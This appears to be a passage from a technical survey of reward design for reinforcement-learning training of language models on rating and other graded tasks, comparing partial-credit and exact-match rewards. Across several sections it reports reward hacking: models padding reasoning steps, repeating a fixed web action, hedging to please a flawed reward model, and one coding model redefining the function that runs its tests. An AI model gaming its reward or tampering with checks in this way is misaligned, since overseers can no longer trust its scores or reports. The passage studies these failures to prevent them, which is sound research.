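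The evaluation measure can therefore decide which reward appears better. The harsh policy in the running example tends to give low grades. If it were equally harsh on every essay, a margin reward would do little to correct it, while exact-match and distance rewards would both move it towards 4. The correlations in these image experiments would not show that difference.

### Minutes, clicks and patches

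For transit delays, Fang and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing reward made training unstable and reduced performance, whereas using the raw error as the reward worked almost as well as their shaped reward. Giving different errors different rewards seems to have mattered more than the exact curve. The language model also beat the strongest baseline by 35% in five-minute accuracy, but this is weaker evidence for partial credit because the two differ in much more than their reward.

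Clicking on a screen is another task where distance is meaningful. The model sees a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings", and gives the coordinates to click. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the point falls inside the target and 0 otherwise. *GUI-G²*, a method from 2025, replaces this with a Gaussian reward that is centred on the target and widens with the target's size. It also adds a reward for predicting the area the target covers. Its accuracy was 93.3%, against 87.4% for the best sparse reward, so the share of wrong clicks fell by almost half. *GUI-Spotlight*, another system, did slightly worse with a dense reward than without one.

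The difference may come from how far the partial credit extends. Suppose a button is 100 pixels wide and the Gaussian's width parameter is half that. A click 60 pixels from the centre lands just outside the button and earns 0.49, while one 100 pixels away earns 0.14. The policy can then learn which way to move from a group of misses. If a reward is graded only inside the button, both clicks earn 0. The grading then teaches the policy only to click nearer the centre of a button it can already hit, which does not raise accuracy if any click on the button counts.

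This explanation is plausible but unproven. *GUI-G²* adds both the area reward and credit outside the target, so its gain can't be attributed to either one alone. *GUI-Spotlight* differs in method too, because its model repeatedly uses tools to narrow its view of the screen before it answers. A proper test would train the same model on the same data twice, once with a full Gaussian reward and once with a Gaussian reward that drops to zero at the edge of the target.

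In software repair, even a good patch is unlikely to match the developers' patch character for character, because programmers can fix the same fault in many ways. *SWE-RL*, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2025, trains a language model to fix reported problems in software. The reward is the textual similarity between the model's patch and the developers' patch, from 0 to 1, or −1 for a malformed answer. The researchers also tried rewarding only identical patches. The similarity reward led to better repairs, and with the exact-match reward, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training.

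### Which conditions favour partial credit

Partial credit can give a group a training signal that exact-match rewards would not only if none of its answers is an exact hit. A group of eight has no exact hits with probability $(1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the chance that an answer is a hit.

| Chance of an exact hit | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups without a hit | 92% | 66% | 17% | 0.4% |

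Software patches belong at the left of this table, while a random guess among five grades is at 20%, so partial credit has less to add on a short rating scale. A strong judge may be further to the right, which is consistent with the lack of improvement when Zhang and colleagues changed the reward on the written digit. Average accuracy can be misleading, though. If a policy has a 95% chance of a hit on half the items and a 5% chance on the other half, its average is 50%, but a third of its groups contain no hit. The policy most needs to improve on the items with a 5% chance, and a study that reports only average accuracy does not show how many of these there are.

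The comparison also depends on how wide a range of answers the all-or-nothing reward accepts. A tolerance band that the policy often reaches already avoids most silent groups, so replacing it with a smooth reward should help less than replacing exact match would. The image experiments fit this expectation, since their gains over the band were small. A finer reward may do more for the speed of learning. In *MR-IQA*, accuracy on 200 images from the training dataset rose faster with the margin reward than with the band, and after three of the ten epochs the smallest model's average correlation over all six test datasets was already 0.814.

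Partial credit has to reward what the evaluation measures, even when it supplies more signal than exact-match rewards. In *MENLO*, half credit helped the model predict the right grades only when combined with a reward for putting the two responses in the right order. A result reported as a correlation may therefore not hold for exact essay grades, and partial credit may produce ties when a ranking is needed.

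## When does a dense reward lead the model away from accuracy?

Partial credit makes learning easier, but it can also change which policy earns the most reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a way of adding rewards that avoids this. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and may collect a reward at each step. A designer adds extra rewards to guide it, a practice known as reward shaping. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

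$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under this rule, any policy that was best without the extra reward is still best with it.

To see why, add up the extra rewards over a path of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

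The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a path can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Adding the same constant to every policy's reward cannot change how the policies rank.

Extra reward that does not come from a potential can change which policy is best. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler example. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step towards the goal adds 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever by repeating them. If the extra reward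 came from a potential, the step back would also lose 3, and the total would be −2.

### Why the theorem does not cover a distance reward

A model that writes a rating fits this setting. The state is the item plus the text so far, each new token is a step, and the discount factor is usually 1. Suppose the gold rating is 4, and the model mentions provisional ratings while it reasons. The designer could set the potential to $1-e/4$, where $e$ is the error of the latest provisional rating, and to zero before the first rating and after the final answer. A rollout whose first provisional rating is 2 gains 0.50, gains another 0.25 when the rating changes to 3, and loses 0.75 when it finishes. The total is zero, as it would be for a rollout that settled on 1.

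In its usual form, GRPO uses only the total reward of each rollout, so this shaping would have no effect on training. A group whose rollouts all get the same reward would still provide no learning signal. The shaping could help only an algorithm that credits each step separately.

A distance reward has an effect because it changes the total reward for each answer. Turning exact match into the linear reward for this essay adds 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0 and 0.75 to the rewards for answers 1 to 5. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover these additions, even if they are described as potentials of the finished answers. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that, for tasks that end, the guarantee holds only if the final potential does not depend on the agent's action, and here the action is the answer itself.

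A distance reward may be harmless even without the guarantee. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that the potential form is necessary when the designer assumes nothing further about the task, but in rating prediction the designer knows more. If the gold rating is certainly 4, answering 4 gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets at most 0.75, so the best answer is the same as under exact match. The best answer can change only when the rating is uncertain, as with the disputed item, where the linear reward changed the best answer from 1 to 2.

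If the designer wanted the most common rating, that reward has the wrong target, because even perfect training would produce the wrong answer. A reward can also fail because its measure is noisy or easy to game, so that poor outputs score well. Even when the most accurate policy would earn the most reward, training can stop at a local optimum that is easy to reach, where small changes to the policy don't help but a very different policy would do better. Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, but it cannot fix a faulty measure or ensure that training finds the best policy.

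### Answering 3 for every essay

The simplest way to earn a high distance reward without doing the task is to give a typical rating every time. Suppose the gold ratings 1 to 5 occur with frequencies 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A policy that always answers 3 is right on 40% of essays, off by one on another 40% and off by two on the rest. Its average linear reward is

$$0.4\times 1 + 0.4\times 0.75 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.80,$$

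and its average exact-match reward is 0.40. Its answers say nothing about any particular essay.

The table compares it with two policies that do read the essays. The harsh reader grades every essay one grade too low, except that essays that deserve a 1 still get a 1. The good reader is exactly right on 70% of essays and off by one grade on the rest.

| Policy | Exact match | Tiered | Linear | Squared |
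| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.925 |
| Harsh reader | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.944 |
| Good reader | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.981 |

The harsh reader's ratings have a correlation of 0.97 with the gold ratings, and a teacher could correct most of them by adding one grade. The constant policy always answers 3, so no correction could recover any information about the gold ratings from its answers. Yet it scores higher than the harsh reader under every reward in the table except the squared one, and its advantage is largest under exact match.

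Exact match can therefore favour a constant guess too, just as distance rewards can. Here 3 is the mode, median and mean of the ratings, and a policy that cannot tell the essays apart does best under all four rewards by always answering 3. The policy has less to gain from reading the essays under the linear reward, where going from the constant guess to perfect accuracy adds only 0.20, compared with 0.60 under exact match.

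A smaller gain is easier for something else to outweigh. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for answering without any reasoning, and the good reader needs to reason. Under the linear reward, the constant policy now earns 1.00 on average and the good reader 0.925. Under exact match, the good reader is still ahead, with 0.70 against 0.60. (GRPO compares rollouts within each essay's group and rescales them, so the bonus at which the order changes would be different.)

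Without such a bonus, always guessing the same rating is at worst a local optimum, because a policy that learned to rate every essay correctly would earn a reward of 1. A distance reward can even make that optimum easier to escape, because when the gold rating is 5, an occasional guess of 4 earns more than the usual 3.

### Do predictions shrink towards the middle?

Predictions that cover a narrower range than the gold ratings are not necessarily a sign of failure. For gold ratings $Y$ and items $x$,

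$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)\big].$$

Under a squared reward, the best prediction for each item is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$, so the variance of the best predictions is the first term on the right. It is smaller than the variance of the ratings whenever the item doesn't fully determine its rating. In the example above, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.10. If the essays explained half of the variance, the ideal predictions, before rounding, would have a standard deviation of 0.77. Shrinkage is a fault when the model's predictions vary less than the ideal ones.

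*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained models with GRPO to predict how people choose between two options, and the models' outputs collapsed completely. On every problem, the models wrote the same reasoning, which computed the expected value of both options, and then predicted 50% for each. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards prevented the collapse, but changing the reward to one minus the squared error or to a negative cross-entropy loss did not, and neither did adding bonuses for varied predictions.

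The collapse looks like a local optimum. Not all the choices in the dataset are evenly split, so a policy that used the problem text could have earned more reward, and the remedy did not change the reward's target. Removing the same division also prevented the collapse in the household simulation described earlier. The result is therefore a reason for caution about continuous predictions under GRPO, but it does not show that rewarding closeness caused the collapse.

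Narrow predictions can also lie far from the middle. *RewardVerse* (2026) compared six models that score generated videos, after converting their scores to a common scale of 1 to 5. Most used a narrow range or clearly departed from human ratings. Two gave mostly scores near the bottom, two gave many near the top, one had several narrow peaks, and one spread its scores fairly broadly. The comparison does not isolate the effect of any model's training reward, so distance rewards may not have contributed to these patterns.

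The closest evidence on partial credit itself comes from *MENLO*, where preference accuracy dropped under half credit. The model may have given more ratings near the middle, which could explain the drop, but the reported measures do not show how spread out the ratings were. A direct test would train one model with an exact-match reward and another with a distance reward, then compare the spread of their predictions on items of known difficulty.

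### Credit for text that looks right

Constant answers became a problem when researchers rewarded a web agent for writing text similar to the correct action. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to use workplace software for tasks such as filling in forms and sorting lists. At each step, the model read the page's code and the previous actions, reasoned, and wrote its next action, such as clicking an element with a given identifier. The reward was based on how closely this action matched a recorded correct one.

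Their main reward gave 1 for the right type of action with the right details and 0.1 for the right type alone, plus 0.1 for correct formatting. They called this reward sparse, although it includes some partial credit. They compared it with a fully dense reward based on the textual similarity between the two actions, and with a mixed version that required the exact type of action and scored the details by similarity.

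With the fully dense reward, the average reward rose quickly to nearly 0.6 and then fluctuated, while the responses became extremely short. The model had learned to repeat the action it saw most often in its prompts, a click on one particular element, which was usually similar enough to the correct action to receive some reward. Under the mixed reward, the model kept writing actions after the tag that should have ended its answer. Zhuang and colleagues report that the sparse reward gave more stable training and better performance.

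Similarity was a poor measure here because it can give a wrong action a high score. Suppose the correct action is `click('a324')` and the model writes `click('a181')`. The strings match in 10 of 13 characters, so a simple character-by-character score would be 0.77, though the formula that Zhuang and colleagues used may give a different number. The click still lands on the wrong element, and an identifier that shared more characters with the correct one would be no more useful. By contrast, if the correct rating is 4, a prediction of 3 is closer than a prediction of 1.

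The similarity measure therefore caused the problem by creating a local optimum that was easy to reach. The correct action still earned the highest similarity, so a model that solved every step would have earned more reward than one that repeated the same click. But repeating the click needed no reasoning and earned much of the reward immediately.

In *SWE-RL*, however, rewarding patches for their similarity to the developers' patches worked better than rewarding only identical ones. Similarity probably worked less well for web actions because they are short and mostly identical in form, so a model can score well by always giving the same answer, whereas no single patch would look much like the fixes for many different faults. How much reward a model can get while ignoring its input seems to matter more than whether the reward is continuous.

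### Rewards for each step of the reasoning

A well-known warning about dense rewards concerns how often the model receives them. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO. The baseline reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. One variant added a score from an outcome reward model, which estimates whether a finished solution is right. Another added scores from a process reward model, which judges each step of the reasoning.

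Neither the outcome model nor the process model improved accuracy when added to the reward. The outcome model made little difference, probably because the training already used the true correctness that this model estimates. The process model made accuracy worse, while the solutions grew longer and had more steps. In one solution, it gave short phrases such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers" scores of 0.98 and 0.97, and it gave even steps with no content between 0.12 and 0.20. The step scores for that solution added up to 146.42. As training went on, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

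Training added up the step scores, so any step with a positive score increased the reward. The model could get a higher reward by padding its solution than by solving the problem, which means the measure could be gamed and the target was wrong. Gao and colleagues found that limiting the total score made training more stable.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes later research by Cheng and colleagues that also identified summing step scores as a main cause of this kind of reward hacking, and greatly reduced it by using the lowest later score instead. In Gao and colleagues' example, the first five steps scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, which add up to 4.78. An empty step worth 0.12 raises the sum to 4.90 but lowers the minimum from 0.93 to 0.12, so using the minimum does not reward padding. The 2024 result is therefore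 evidence against summing step scores, not against all step-level feedback.

A distance reward on a final rating avoids this exploit because the model receives it only once and it cannot exceed 1, so the model can't collect more reward by repeating steps. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change what an agent prefers to do.

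In one study, a language model wrote extra rewards for small agents learning to move through grid worlds. In a recurring failure called reward flooding, an agent could collect these rewards without completing its task. On LavaGap, a task of crossing a room while avoiding lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without extra rewards and 38.2% with the language model's first version. Revising the rewards after short trial runs raised success to 54.4%, still below the result without extra rewards. On a larger task that required finding a key and opening a door, the revised rewards raised success from 2.3% without extra rewards to 97.6%.

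Success on LavaGap varied widely across the ten runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The contrast still fits the earlier pattern that partial credit helps most where success is rare. It also suggests that extra rewards can lead an agent away from its task when it already succeeds fairly often.

### Is all-or-nothing credit harder to game?

Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, and that every added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. This is a good argument against adding a text-similarity score or a length bonus, but it applies less to replacing exact match with a distance reward. Both rewards depend only on the prediction and the gold rating, so the distance reward gives the policy no new feature of its output to manipulate. However, it does give credit for wrong answers, so a policy can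 collect reward by repeating one fixed answer if that answer is often close.

Programming tasks allow a direct comparison of dense and all-or-nothing rewards, because a program may pass some of its tests and fail others. Rewarding the share of tests passed can also favor a constant guess. If the right output is "no" in eight of ten tests, a program that always prints "no" earns 0.8 under this reward and zero under an all-or-nothing one.

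*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that partial credit of this kind gave a clear advantage early in training. By the end, it had only slightly improved the chance that a single attempt passed every test. When the model had more attempts at each task, the all-or-nothing reward was more likely to produce at least one correct program. In the main experiment, the model solved nearly the same training tasks under both rewards, differing on only 97. Partial credit seems to have sped up learning without greatly extending what the model could solve. It may have done worse over many attempts because the model's programs had become more alike, so further attempts added less.

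Neither kind of credit is reliable if the model can tamper with the tests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a coding task in which a model learned to redefine the function that runs the tests.

Exact match has weaknesses too. If 90% of the essays in a dataset are rated 3, a model that always answers 3 earns an average reward of 0.90 without reading any of them. Zhuang and colleagues also had to add a penalty of 0.9 to their sparse reward to stop the model from writing extra text after its action.

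The model can also exploit the code that reads its answer. If that code gives full credit whenever the gold rating appears anywhere in the response, a response that lists every number from 1 to 5 would earn a reward of 1 on every essay. A distance reward would also give it 1 if it used the number in the response closest to the gold rating.

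## How can a reward be made informative and kept tied to accuracy?

Researchers have tried several ways to keep the extra information in a graded reward while still training the model to be accurate. One is to give every right answer a higher reward than any wrong answer. Another is to merge scores when the differences between them are too small to be meaningful. Other methods cap the reward or make it stricter as training goes on.

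### Ranking wrong answers below right ones

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, trained models on mathematics with a method they call HERO, which combines two signals. A rule-based checker accepts or rejects the final answer, and a reward model, a network trained to score answers, gives each one a continuous score $m$. The checker's verdict sets the range in which the reward must fall, and the score only decides where in that range it falls:

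$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the checker rejects the answer}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta z & \text{if the checker accepts it}\end{cases}\qquad z=\frac{m-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest reward-model scores among answers to the same problem with the same verdict, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected answer always receives less than an accepted one, whatever the reward model's scores.

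The checkers and the reward model make different mistakes. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the best checker accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, with a low threshold, accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 2,000 problems of either kind.

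| Reward | Easy-to-check training: easy tests | Hard tests | Hard-to-check training: easy tests | Hard tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

The best weighted sum of the two signals did about as well as the checker alone, scoring 58.7 on the easy tests and 61.4 on one of the hard ones, compared with 58.3 and 61.0 for the checker. HERO reached 62.0 and 73.2. Most of its gain on the easy tests came from grading the rejected answers, since the model scored 61.4 on those tests even with a flat reward for accepted answers.

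The reward model was dangerous by itself. In one run on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard test set, fell from about 75% at step 50 to under 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. (The reward-model rows in the table are much higher, so they presumably come from earlier checkpoints.)

HERO's narrow ranges don't limit the reward model's influence when the checker rejects a whole group, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels $\alpha$ and the update then depends entirely on the reward model's scores. HERO also multiplies the rewards on each problem by a weight that grows with the spread of those scores. The same division would cancel this weight, so unless the reported gain of 1.2 points on the easy tests is noise, the code must apply the weight in some other way. HERO's main drawback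 is the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter reward model on every rollout. A 72-billion-parameter reward model was no better overall.

Rating prediction doesn't need a second model, because the gold rating already shows how far off each wrong answer is. Exact match can separate hits from misses, and distance can order the misses. On a scale of 1 to 5, with $e$ as the absolute error, one such reward is

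$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e=0\\ k\,(1-e/4) & \text{if } e\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

Setting $k=1$ gives the linear reward and $k=0$ gives exact match. With $k=0.4$, misses of one, two, three and four grades earn 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. The group in the running example has one 4, two 3s, four 2s and one 1. Under this reward, the 4 gets an advantage of +2.58, each 3 gets −0.05, each 2 gets −0.42 and the 1 gets −0.80. In a group without a 4, the factor $k$ cancels and the 3s get the same positive advantage as under the linear reward. Near misses therefore guide the policy until hits appear, and are roughly neutral after that.

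### Merging differences that are only noise

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that continuous scores from reward models are often too fine-grained. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", one popular reward model gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won a title there that year. It gives a higher score than Farah's, −18.8, to Jack Sock, who did not win one.

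They measure two properties of a reward model, both with a tolerance $\epsilon$ for small gaps. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than $\epsilon$. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within $\epsilon$ of each other. Suppose that true quality comes in whole steps, that each step adds 1 to the score, and that the score also contains noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise never reverses the order of two unequal answers, so this reward model would have perfect accuracy on a benchmark of better and worse answers. For answers one step apart,

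$$\text{discriminative ability} = 1-\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2},\qquad \text{specificity} = \epsilon(2-\epsilon).$$

At $\epsilon=0$ the specificity is zero, since two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score. A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability, and their average is highest, at 5/6, when $\epsilon = 2/3$. If there are only two levels of quality, a threshold halfway between them makes specificity and discriminative ability both equal to 1, but the designer has to know where the threshold belongs.

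Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times with a random 2% of its units switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout). They then compute the probability that two scores differ by less than a chosen gap. They put answers in the same cluster only if this probability is high for every pair in it, and replace the scores with the clusters' ranks, such as 1, 2 and 3. If all the answers to a prompt land in one cluster, the group gives no training signal, as intended when the answers are equally good. But merging cannot correct a wrong order. Farah and Sock are half a point apart, so at best merging gives them the same reward.

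Viswanathan and colleagues tested how clustering scores affects reward hacking by deliberately building a flaw into a reward model. In 80% of its training pairs, the preferred answer was the one that followed the instructions. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedged wording, such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse, while its hedging kept growing. Its answer to a riddle went from "most likely a Casino" to a string of clauses that each contained "possibly". A policy trained on clustered scores hedged much less and kept its accuracy, on average over three runs. Clipping extreme scores worked well when only 10% of the pairs favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%.

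They then compared raw and clustered scores from four existing reward models on three tests, with two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they count the other 14 as level. In one of those 14, the average mathematics score over three runs fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with clustering. This counts as level only because one run collapsed, which raised the standard deviation to 28.3. In another comparison, clustering raised the mathematics score from 39.5 to 45.9, still below the starting model's 47.2. All of these policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

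Clustering lengthened training by about 15%. It also requires a gap and a probability threshold for each reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues chose these values using 13 handwritten prompts.

### Rewards with a ceiling

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has fixed limits, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the reward model's score $m$ for an answer with its scores for $M$ reference answers from the starting model:

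$$r = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma\big(m-m^{\text{ref}}_j\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Each term is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Raising the new answer's score from 0 to 2 points above the reference's adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 6 points above adds less than 0.02. The policy therefore gains little from pushing the score very high, where it is least likely to reflect quality.

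Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model, was trained with PPO, and another language model compared its answers with those of the starting model. When the raw score was the reward, the score kept rising while the trained model won a smaller share of the comparisons. After one pass through the data, its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 0.1%, compared with 70.8% with PAR. Rescaling the score between its lowest and highest values so far gave 67.0%, which suggests that the exact curve matters less than having some limit. But a limit alone is not enough, since clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its mean gave a final win rate of 0%.

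PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's second network, which works poorly when rewards are very large. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably matters too, since it scales the small gaps in the levelled-off part of the reward back up to full size. Fu and colleagues also found that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint. It mostly kept the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

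A reward for rating prediction should copy the ceiling but keep rising as the prediction approaches the gold rating. Levelling off is useful with a reward model because its highest scores are the ones to distrust. In rating prediction, the highest rewards go to predictions close to the gold rating, which is what the designer wants. A reward that is nearly flat near the target, such as squared error, therefore reduces precision there without protecting against anything.

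### Moving from a graded reward to an exact one

Training can start with a continuous reward, while exact hits are rare, and move to an exact-match reward later. The evidence for this is thin. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems for 200 steps. One run used only the continuous reward for the first 50 steps, shifted weight linearly to the exact-match reward over the next 100, and used only the exact-match reward for the last 50. Another run did the reverse.

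| Reward | Accuracy on 100 problems |
| --- | --- |
| Exact answer, plus a small bonus for format | 40% |
| Continuous | 28% |
| Continuous, then exact | 33% |
| Exact, then continuous | 33% |

According to the paper's abstract, the hybrids converged faster and trained more stably, but its results do not support that. Both hybrids were less accurate than the exact reward, and the one that ended on the exact reward had the least stable rewards of the four runs. The order of the schedule made no difference to accuracy. With one seed and 100 test problems, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so even the gap between 40% and 33% could be due to chance.

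The experiment also provides little evidence about rewarding closeness, because its continuous reward mixed numerical closeness with the model's confidence in its own text, the length of its reasoning, and the presence of mathematical symbols and words like "first". Sahoo found that the confidence part of the reward rose quickly while correctness hardly improved.

For ratings, mixing exact match with weight $w$ and the linear reward with weight $1-w$ gives the reward from the HERO discussion, with $k=1-w$. A schedule that moves from the linear reward to exact match therefore lowers $k$ from 1 to 0. Under GRPO, near misses in groups without a hit keep their full advantage until $k$ reaches zero and then lose it, so the transition is less gradual than the schedule. If the policy still hits only 5% of the time at that point, two thirds of its groups of eight stop providing a learning signal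 at once. It would be safer to lower $k$ according to the measured hit rate instead of the step number, and a fixed value such as 0.4 may make a schedule unnecessary.

### When to add grades and when to remove them

HERO's extra grades improved training where the checker had given the same reward to wrong answers of different quality. Clustering also improved training, by removing reward gaps between answers of the same quality. More variance in the reward speeds up learning, as Razin and colleagues found, but the variance has to come from differences in answer quality.

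If quality means closeness to the gold rating, a distance reward on whole-number ratings passes both of Viswanathan and colleagues' tests, because two predictions with the same error always earn the same reward and a smaller error always earns more. Merging grades would only lose information. Exact match passes only the first test, specificity.

Two decimal predictions can differ by 0.02, which is far less than the noise in an average of ten people's ratings. Rounding each prediction's error to the nearest quarter of a grade before computing the reward would remove most such gaps. This would probably do little harm, since widening the tolerance band for image scores from 0.15 to 0.50 made no clear difference to correlation.

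If a judge supplies the score, the designer can have it grade the same answers several times. The scale is too fine for that judge if its repeated grades of one answer differ as much as its grades of different answers.

### Choosing a reward for a rating task

These steps need only the starting model and some items with gold ratings.

1. Sample eight answers for each of a few hundred items, and score the same answers under every reward being considered. Count the silent groups for each reward. If exact match leaves few silent groups, partial credit has little to add. If most groups contain eight identical answers, no reward will help until the policy's answers vary more.
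2. Decide whether the prediction should be the most common rating, the median or the mean, and whether the gold value is one person's rating or an average. Exact match favours the mode, the linear reward the median and the squared reward the mean.
3. Choose a reward with fixed limits, and give unreadable answers the lowest value. For quantities with a long tail, such as delays, measure the error on a logarithmic scale or set a maximum error. Leave out small bonuses for length or style, since they can take over in groups whose answers are otherwise tied.
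4. If exact hits matter, make a hit worth clearly more than a near miss.
5. Compute the average reward of the best constant guess, and report how far the policy gets from there to a perfect score. If the constant earns 0.80 and the policy 0.925, it has covered 62.5% of the distance.

For the fourth step, a simple bound shows how much partial credit is safe. Let $c$ be the most that a miss can earn, and let $p(m)$ be the probability of the most common rating $m$. Answering $m$ earns at least $p(m)$ on average, and answering some other rating $a$ earns at most $p(a)+c\,(1-p(a))$. The most common rating is therefore still the best answer if

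$$c < \frac{p(m)-p(a)}{1-p(a)}\quad\text{for every other rating } a.$$

For the disputed item, where 45% of raters gave a 1 and 25% gave a 5, this bound allows $c$ up to about 0.27. The bound is cautious, because if credit falls linearly with error, 1 remains the best answer until a near miss receives 0.70. The linear reward gives a near miss 0.75, which is slightly above that limit.

### What to watch during training

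The training reward cannot reveal its own faults, so the designer needs other measurements on items that the policy has not trained on.

| Pattern on held-out items | Likely meaning | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean error falls, exact accuracy does not rise | Misses are getting closer without becoming hits | Lower the credit for near misses if only hits count |
| Exact accuracy rises, correlation falls | The policy gives the most common grade more often | Compare it with the best constant guess |
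| Correlation is high, and so is mean error | The predictions are shifted or squeezed together | Fit a correction on separate labelled items |
| Histogram of predictions is narrower than that of gold ratings | Reasonable caution, or a policy that ignores the item | Check items that all raters gave a 1 or a 5 |
| Answer length changes steadily, accuracy does not | The reward favours length, or the reasoning no longer affects the rating | Read samples and test the ratings without the reasoning |
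| Training reward rises, nothing else improves | Memorised ratings, or an exploit in the code or judge | Read the answers with the highest rewards |
| Seeds differ more than rewards do | The comparison is undecided | Run more seeds and look at each one separately |

No single number in this table is enough. Suppose ten held-out essays have gold ratings of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the reward is linear. Early in training, the policy grades every essay one point too low, except the first, which it correctly grades 1 because that is the lowest grade. Later, it grades almost every essay 4.

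| Policy | Predictions, in the same order | Exact | Mean error | Reward | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.98 |
| Later | 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.825 | 0.62 |
| Always 4 | 4 for every essay | 40% | 0.9 | 0.775 | undefined |
| Early, plus one grade | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.98 |

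Reward, exact accuracy and mean error all improved from the early policy to the later one, but the later policy's grades barely distinguish weak essays from strong ones. The correlation shows this decline, as does a histogram of the grades, because the later policy uses only two of the five. The later policy also closes only 22% of the gap between always guessing 4 and a perfect score.

A squared reward would have fallen slightly, from 0.944 to 0.931, because the later policy makes two errors of two grades. The later policy is still better for someone who will use the ratings exactly as written. The early policy is much better for someone who only needs to rank the essays, or who can mark a few by hand and notice that the model is one grade too harsh.
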